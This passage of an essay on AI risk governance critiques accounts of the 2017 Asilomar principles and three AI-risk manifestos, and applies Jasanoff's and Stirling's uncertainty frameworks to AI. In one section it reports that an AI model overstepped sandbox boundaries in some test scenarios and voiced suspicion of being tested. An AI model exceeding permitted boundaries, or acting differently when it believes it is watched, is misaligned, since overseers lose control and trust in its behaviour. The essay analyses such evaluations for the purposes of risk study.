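In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers to the same conference centre for a meeting that produced 23 principles. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that FLI copied the faults of the 1975 model. They say the meeting shut out the public, strengthened the industry's control over its own regulation, and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority.

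Several of Blue and Hogan's facts conflict with FLI's own pages. They give the attendance as over 1,000, but the list in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) has 157 people, including one unidentified person in the group photograph. IIIM, an Icelandic institute whose director attended, gives 150. Blue and Hogan may have confused attendance with signatures, which CSER, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, put at more than 1,500. They name Meredith Whittaker among the critics of AI who were "conspicuously absent", but she is on the list. Kate Crawford, whose book they cite for the environmental harm of AI, is also on the list and spoke on the law panel. They also count the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) among the missing, but Timnit Gebru did not found it until 2021.

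Their account of the programme is slanted too. They write that much of it concerned ways around regulation and the inevitability of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But the session on superintelligence was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", and the policy panel included the heads of the American Civil Liberties Union and of Human Rights Watch's arms division. One session title does support Hurlbut's account. It was about how to update legal systems and treaties "to keep pace with AI", which implies that the technology leads and the law follows.

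The criticism of the procedure is better supported. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains that the organisers drew up a list from existing reports, surveyed invitees, revised the list in small groups at the meeting, and kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. Outsiders could sign the final principles but did not help write them. A 90 per cent rule also tends to favour uncontroversial wording. The computer scientist Dan Weld signed the principles but objected that one of them, on not assuming limits to future AI, distracted from nearer problems such as job losses. His objection appears on the institute's website as a comment on the finished text.

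Blue and Hogan note that the biologists in 1975 confined themselves to the hazards they knew best, whereas the AI researchers took up dangers that nobody had yet seen. Expert control can therefore widen the definition of risk to include distant and speculative dangers, as well as narrow it. The two meetings were alike only in that specialists chose which risks to consider. Blue and Hogan also stress that publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, while FLI's sponsors included Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and its organising committee included senior people from Google and Microsoft. Berg had warned in 2008 that this kind of self-government would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

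### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare rival visions of AI risk by asking the same four sets of questions about one text from each of three camps. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents the existential risk camp. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationism, the view that AI should develop as fast as possible. DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022) represents critical scholarship on present harms.

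| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control superintelligence | Abundance through growth and technology | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order | Careless laboratories endanger everyone | Builders and markets create progress; regulators obstruct it | Communities share in research and receive pay for it |
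| Science and technology | AI takes over invention from people | Technology can solve any material problem | Research is political, and not building can be right |
| Human agency | A short time remains to create an "off switch" | Free markets lead to prosperity if left alone | AI deepens inequality unless people organise against it |

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three texts are deterministic. Each presents a future that will arrive unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. They include DAIR in this, even though it explicitly rejects inevitability. They fear that such thinking crowds out more flexible policies, such as monitoring AI systems in use and reclassifying their risks as evidence comes in.

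"Determinism" seems the wrong word for much of this. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will spread without antibiotics is not a fatalist, and MIRI's warning is conditional in the same way. The charge fits Andreessen better, since he treats one route to prosperity as the only one, but almost any argument for a policy contains a conditional forecast.

Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot, and its three texts can illustrate three positions but cannot establish what most people in each camp believe. They looked for manifesto-style documents from prominent sources. People write manifestos to say that the moment is decisive, so the shared urgency may come partly from the genre. DAIR's text is mainly about how to conduct research, which makes it hard to compare with the other two, which are forecasts. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find echoes of the texts in public policy,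 such as the computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but they concede that they cannot explain how the ideas would have reached policymakers. By Jasanoff's definition, an imaginary needs institutional support, which three manifestos cannot demonstrate. Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act, which they cite, is a better basis for claims about how interest groups differ.

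Blue and Hogan miss a difference between Andreessen's manifesto and MIRI's text. The manifesto closely matches Hurlbut's imaginary, in which law is a brake on science, while MIRI asks governments to act before the technology arrives. Existential-risk advocates may still rely on experts to say what is coming, but many are not trying to prevent legal regulation.

### Where a forecast comes from and whether it is true

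Even if a small circle of philosophers and rich donors did spread the idea that AI could end humanity, that would not make it false. Biologists in 1975 had an obvious interest in finding the risks of their research manageable, but the evidence that they were manageable came from decades of experiments, and studying the biologists' motives could not have replaced it. Likewise, whether people can keep control of advanced AI depends on how the systems behave and who deploys them.

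People who cannot check a forecast can still consider its source, and they have reason to discount a prediction that benefits whoever makes it. This is hard to do with AI, because a company may gain by advertising its product as immensely powerful but lose by describing it as something governments should stop.

Hurlbut's argument concerns who decides, so it doesn't depend on the forecast being false. One can believe that extinction is a serious possibility and also that 157 invited guests should not settle what to do about it. Blue and Hogan's argument is easier to challenge, because they call the principles a "harmful diversion" from existing harms. That claim depends on where attention and money would otherwise have gone, which they do not measure. The principles also address personal privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons.

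The same method also applies to accounts of present-day harm. Scholars who study surveillance or biased software also have institutions, funders and a view of the good society, as the inclusion of DAIR in the three-text comparison shows. A long-standing rule in STS is to explain the beliefs one accepts in the same way as those one rejects. Blue and Hogan break this rule when they trace the fear of extinction to an ideology but treat present harms simply as well documented. They could reply that present harms are better documented, which is true of many of them. But that reply relies on evidence, which an advocate of existential risk is equally entitled to cite.

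The worry has also spread well beyond the guests at the 2017 meeting. In an open letter in March 2023, FLI raised the prospect of nonhuman minds that might one day replace people and called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Blue and Hogan report that the letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures. No doubt many of the signatories learned this fear from an elite, but people also learned about caesium and fine particles from experts, and few would dismiss those concerns for that reason.

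The signatures do not show how common the worry is among the public, because signatories select themselves and some may have wanted a pause for other reasons. An open letter also falls short of the deliberation that *CRISPR Democracy* calls for, because the organisers write the text. People who sign it have not said whether survival matters more to them than their jobs or privacy, or who else should have a say in what happens next.

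## Methods proposed by Jasanoff and Stirling, and their use for AI

Jasanoff and Stirling have proposed ways to widen a risk assessment while experts are still working on it. Jasanoff offers four questions to ask alongside the calculations. Stirling offers a scheme for classifying what assessors don't know, and an interview method for cases where people disagree about what matters.

### Jasanoff's four questions

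In her 2003 article, Jasanoff calls risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling "technologies of hubris", and makes three criticisms of them. First, analysts using these methods concentrate on what they know, and their skill makes the result look complete as well as rigorous. The forecast for the Cumbrian lambs, for example, was exact about excretion but wrong about soil. Second, the methods cut political discussion short, because people who cannot phrase an objection in the experts' terms struggle to be heard, and the experts decide which parts of a problem count as technical. Third, institutions tend to learn only the lessons that fit their original assumptions. After gas from a US-designed chemical plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but she writes that nobody developed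 a method for assessing what can go wrong when a technology moves between very different industrial cultures.

She proposes "technologies of humility", meaning methods and institutional habits that address the limits of prediction, and organises them around four topics:

- Framing: what is the purpose? A belief that violence is genetic, for instance, may discourage people from looking for social causes they could control.
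- Vulnerability: who will be hurt? Assessors usually answer with physical categories, such as children or the most exposed, and leave out history, place and social ties, which affect how well a person copes.
- Distribution: who benefits? European policymakers briefly considered judging biotechnology by its social and economic effects, then dropped the idea.
- Learning: how can we know? One failure can support several explanations, and the people in charge may prefer a different one from the people who were harmed.

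Jasanoff wants these questions to "complement the predictive approaches", so a regulator who adopted them would still calculate probabilities. The questions are starting points more than procedures. She describes the four topics as pebbles thrown into a pond, "with untested force", and does not say what a regulator should do when people give conflicting answers.

Jasanoff made a related complaint about AI in April 2024. On a podcast transcribed in Harvard Gazette's *Is AI friend or foe?*, she said that people connected AI with extinction but offered "very little specificity about the pathways". She asked whether they imagined AI systems taking over nuclear arsenals or people losing the capacity to think.

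Jasanoff's criticism was already too sweeping as a description of the research. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2023 overview by Dan Hendrycks and others with concrete accounts of how people might misuse AI or lose control of it. More detailed work has followed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries to trace causal chains from an AI system's capabilities to harm in society. Other researchers have broken AI-assisted cyberattacks into steps and estimated how much AI helps with each. But tracing how AI could contribute to a cyberattack doesn't show how it could cause extinction, and Jackson and colleagues say that loss-of-control scenarios are harder to map because they have no historical precedent. Jasanoff's criticism therefore still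 applies to some extent to research on extinction, but much less to research on cyberattacks.

In a later interview with Harvard Magazine, *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, Jasanoff lists seven questions for judging how far experts should decide a matter alone. Who posed the questions for the experts? Who claims expert knowledge, on what authority and using what evidence? What oversight do they face, what room is there for opposing views, and how are disagreements settled? The list is not specific to AI, but the first question is awkward for a company that assesses its own models, because the company usually chose what to test.

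### Stirling's matrix

Stirling starts from what a risk estimate requires, which is a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. Assessors may lack a sound basis for either or both. In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, he sets out the four resulting conditions in a matrix and suggests methods for each.

| | Agreed, well-defined outcomes | Disputed or poorly defined outcomes |
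|---|---|---|
| Sound basis for probabilities | Risk: risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis | Ambiguity: public deliberation, multicriteria mapping |
| No sound basis for probabilities | Uncertainty: scenarios, ranges, sensitivity tests | Ignorance: monitoring, reversible steps, a diversity of options |

A sensitivity test recalculates a result under different assumptions. It is of little use against ignorance, because an analyst can vary only the assumptions that somebody has thought of. Chlorofluorocarbons are the usual example. Before scientists understood how these chemicals behave in the stratosphere, nobody had considered the possibility of an ozone hole, so nobody had estimated its probability.

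In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Stirling uses nuclear safety to show what happens when experts treat uncertainty as risk. Models used by regulators suggested that a reactor would suffer a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. After Chernobyl and three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011, he puts the actual rate at more than one per 4,000 reactor-years. With about 400 reactors in the world, that would mean a large release roughly every ten years.

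His figure also depends on how accidents are counted. It appears to count the three Fukushima meltdowns separately, although one tsunami caused them all. Counting two accidents would halve the rate to about one in 8,000, still about 125 times the modelled rate. Counting accidents exposed the error in the modelled rate, so the case supports checking risk numbers against experience at least as strongly as it supports distrusting them.

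Stirling wants expert advice to be "plural and conditional", meaning that advisers would present several defensible answers and state the assumptions behind each. As evidence, he compares 32 major studies of modern coal power, all of which expressed its risks as a cost per kilowatt-hour. He plotted them on a scale that ran from a hundredth of a cent to a thousand cents. In his *Nature* article, he makes a similar comparison across several energy technologies. Single studies reported narrow ranges, but the literature as a whole gave policymakers no clear consensus.

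Anyone who read only one study would have been badly misled about how much experts agreed. But the spread between studies does not show how much of the disagreement came from values. The coal studies dated from 1979 to 1995, and some included global warming while others left it out. Better science could remove some of these differences, and stating the assumptions would help show which ones.

### Mapping a dispute over a crop

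Multicriteria mapping is Stirling's main method for ambiguity. *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) describes a trial of it on genetically modified (GM) oilseed rape in Britain. Sue Mayer belonged to GeneWatch, a campaign group concerned about GM technology, and the food company Unilever paid for the study. In 1998 and 1999 the researchers worked with twelve specialists from government, universities, industry and campaign groups.

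Each specialist compared six ways of farming: organic, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three kinds of regulation. Between them, the specialists added 18 options and defined 117 criteria. They scored the options on each criterion twice, once under optimistic assumptions and once under pessimistic ones, and weighted the criteria by importance. Combining the scores and weights gave each option a range of overall scores. The researchers kept each specialist's results separate instead of averaging them, as an ordinary analysis would have done.

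Every participant, including those from government and industry, had at least one criterion that official regulation did not cover. Across a wide range of views, organic farming scored better than GM crops on environmental criteria. It also tended to score best overall, though participants disagreed more about that. Only the government advisers preferred voluntary control of GM crops, which was government policy at the time, to statutory control. Supporters and opponents of GM crops were also closer than their public statements suggested. One industry participant scored organic farming as highly as any GM option, and one opponent conceded that some GM options at their best might match some alternatives at their worst.

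The judgements of twelve people chosen to represent known positions cannot show that organic farming is best, or how many Britons thought it was. The finding about regulation is less striking than it sounds, because no regulator could cover every criterion that twelve people might invent, and some criteria may deserve to be left out. The more interesting finding is that participants differed mainly over which issues to include and how to frame them, and less over technical uncertainties or the weights. If that holds more generally, further data on GM crops would have changed few minds.

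The trial included no ordinary citizens. Burgess, Stirling and colleagues later developed a version, described in *Deliberative mapping*, in which citizens and specialists took part in the same appraisal. A team that included Stirling used it to compare responses to Britain's shortage of donor kidneys. The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* lists selected applications on topics from obesity to geoengineering, but none on AI.

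### One AI safety rating in four parts

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) that the model overstepped the boundaries of a test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for an earlier model. Stirling has not analysed this case, and the sorting below only illustrates how one might use the matrix.

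The measured rate belongs under risk because the outcome is defined, testers can repeat the scenarios, and ordinary statistics apply. With 1,000 scenarios, for example, the margin of error on 3.1 per cent would be about one percentage point either way, far too small to explain the fall from 39 per cent.

How the rate carries over to real use is a matter of uncertainty, because the test environment was deliberately weak and nobody knows how often real work offers a similar opening. Suppose the model overstepped in 3.1 per cent of the cases where it could. If one task in a hundred offered the chance, a million tasks would produce 310 oversteps. If one in 100,000 did, they would produce fewer than one. The 3.1 per cent may not hold either, because the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder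 to predict.

Deciding what counts as serious harm involves ambiguity. A security officer may count every overstep, because the boundary was the safeguard, while an insurer may count only those that cost money. The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is good news for the officer but less informative for the insurer, since the remaining oversteps could be the expensive ones. More testing would not settle which way of counting is right.

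Unforeseen failures fall under what Stirling calls ignorance. The test did not cover them, so the 3.1 per cent does not include them. Stirling's methods for ignorance would be to monitor the model in use, release it in stages, keep the ability to withdraw it, and avoid making a hospital or a bank depend on a single model.

Plural and conditional advice would replace "low" with a statement of the conditions under which that rating holds. The risk might be low if real tasks seldom resemble the test and harm is defined as financial loss, but unknown for failures outside the list. Anthropic disclosed one such condition when it warned about the model's suspicion, but anyone who hears only the rating will miss it.

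### What AI risk assessors do now

Current guidance begins with the calculation that Stirling would reserve for one cell of the matrix. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda discussed by more than 100 people from 11 countries, says that assessors should mainly find out how bad a harm could be and how likely it is, then check whether the risk crosses a threshold that demands action. The agenda covers a fairly broad range of harms, including misinformation, effects on work and privacy, and dangerous capabilities.

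Specialists in risk modelling are more cautious about the numbers. Jackson and colleagues (2026), drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, report no consensus on what the state of the art is. They note that most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at the others. For an attack with five steps, each with an even chance of success, the overall chance is about 3 per cent if the steps are independent, but 50 per cent if the same skill decides all five.

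The workshop's participants expected to need several models and saw this as an advantage. If models built on different assumptions give similar results, modellers can be more confident in those results, and if the results differ, modellers can see which assumptions matter most. The same safeguard may also work best in two models that give very different figures for expected damage. Using several models in this way is close to what Stirling recommends for uncertainty. Accidents exposed the flaws in the nuclear estimates, but AI modellers lack this check because the catastrophes they model have not happened.

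They have given less attention to ambiguity. Wisakanto and colleagues sort AI risks by whether assessors are aware of them and whether they understand them. Their scheme has no separate category for dangers that everyone understands but people rank differently. The workshop paper concentrates on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, and leaves out job losses and algorithmic bias. A group of 22 has to limit its subject, but the people most worried about losing their jobs did not help choose the limits. Participants noted that broad participation can add legitimacy but also make agreement harder.

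### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The European Union's AI Act leaves much of this decision to companies. It bans some uses of AI as an "unacceptable risk" and requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice asks each signatory to set and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by numerical thresholds, which Jackson and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A defender of the Red Book could cite SB 53 as evidence that a legislature can make such a choice openly and in advance. But SB 53 settles only what counts as catastrophic, and companies still choose the scenarios and estimate the probabilities.

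European regulators also have to decide how much testing to demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, explain the legal test in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. A required evaluation must be informative enough to be worth doing, no equally effective alternative may be less burdensome, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. They apply these conditions to three evaluations of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The cheapest gives the model so much help that failing is informative but passing is only a weak sign of danger. The most realistic is the most expensive. A regulator might begin with the cheapest and demand a harder one only if the model does well.

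Mougan and colleagues say that choosing between such tests takes "normative judgment", particularly where evidence is incomplete, and they hope that better methods will leave less to judgement. The Red Book committee had the same hope about chemicals. Stirling would expect some judgement to remain however good the tests became, because the burden falls on the company, the benefit goes mostly to other people, and measurement cannot determine how much burden a given benefit justifies.

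Orwat and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and assessors cannot measure a risk to dignity or fairness until somebody has decided what those terms mean. Orwat and colleagues list the choices this involves, including which metrics to use, how to add up different risks, how to balance conflicting values and what level of risk to accept. They argue that the Act leaves some of these choices to companies and standards bodies with too little democratic legitimacy, and call for further political debate about them.

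Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) had reached a related conclusion in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, written before the spread of chatbots and about software that helps organisations make decisions about people. From the history of impact assessment in other fields, they concluded that assessors construct "impacts" to stand in for harms. For example, a company may record a difference in error rates when the harm to the person affected is a lost benefit payment. They call impacts "co-constructed", and recommend defining them with the people affected so that the measure stays close to the harm. This advice is sound where a harm has already occurred and someone can describe it, but it is harder to follow for the catastrophes discussed at the 2026 workshop.

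### Objections from people who have to decide

A regulator must eventually allow a release or stop it, and either decision implies a view about how likely failure is. If a release is worth $10 million and a failure would cost $1 billion, going ahead makes financial sense only if the chance of failure is below 1 per cent. On this view, regulators who refuse to give a probability are still relying on one and are only hiding it.

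Stirling replies that a number always reflects particular assumptions, and that interested parties have strong incentives to choose assumptions that produce the number they want. This is a good reason to publish several estimates, but not to withhold them all. If every reasonable estimate is below 1 per cent, the regulator can act without choosing between them. If some are above 1 per cent and others below, the regulator knows which assumption the decision depends on and must take responsibility for accepting it.

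Plural advice may also help people who profit from doubt. Tobacco companies spent decades presenting the link between smoking and cancer as unsettled, and would have welcomed a rule that advisers must publish every opinion. Stirling's scheme partly addresses this, because well-established evidence belongs under risk, where a single expert consensus is appropriate. Conditional advice also requires dissenters to state an assumption that others can test. But someone has to decide which cell a question belongs in, and a company will probably claim uncertainty when the evidence is against it and insist on a risk number when that number is low.

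Delay is a more practical difficulty. The GM crop study took fifteen months, long enough for an AI company to release several models. It needed only about six person-months of work, so a larger team could move faster, but participants in the 2026 workshop already doubted that risk modelling and AI testing had the resources to keep up. Publishing disagreement need not itself slow a decision. For example, the Bank of England's interest-rate committee discloses each member's vote and still sets one rate.

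The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to precaution, which Stirling defends. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, because all of them carry some risk. Blocking a medical AI system might prevent errors but leave diseases undetected. He says people think the principle gives guidance only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

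Stirling treats precaution as a way of assessing options, not a rule for rejecting them. In *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*, first published in *EMBO Reports* in 2004, Stirling and Mayer contrast asking "Is this safe?" with asking "What would be safest?" British field trials show how much the choice of comparison matters. GM beet and spring oilseed rape harmed wildlife compared with conventional varieties, while GM maize benefited it. Some scientists objected that the proper comparison was with conventionally bred crops that tolerate the same herbicides. Similarly, an overstep rate of 3.1 per cent looks good beside 39 per cent, but a company deciding whether to give the work to an AI system or to a person needs to compare the system with the person.

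This version of precaution avoids Sunstein's paradox because it examines the risks of every option, including doing nothing. But it gives less guidance than a rule would, since assessors can always add another option or test. Mougan and colleagues suggest that regulators reconcile precaution with proportionality by continuing to evaluate a model until they have adequate confidence in the risk estimate. The confidence they need depends partly on who would suffer if the estimate were wrong.
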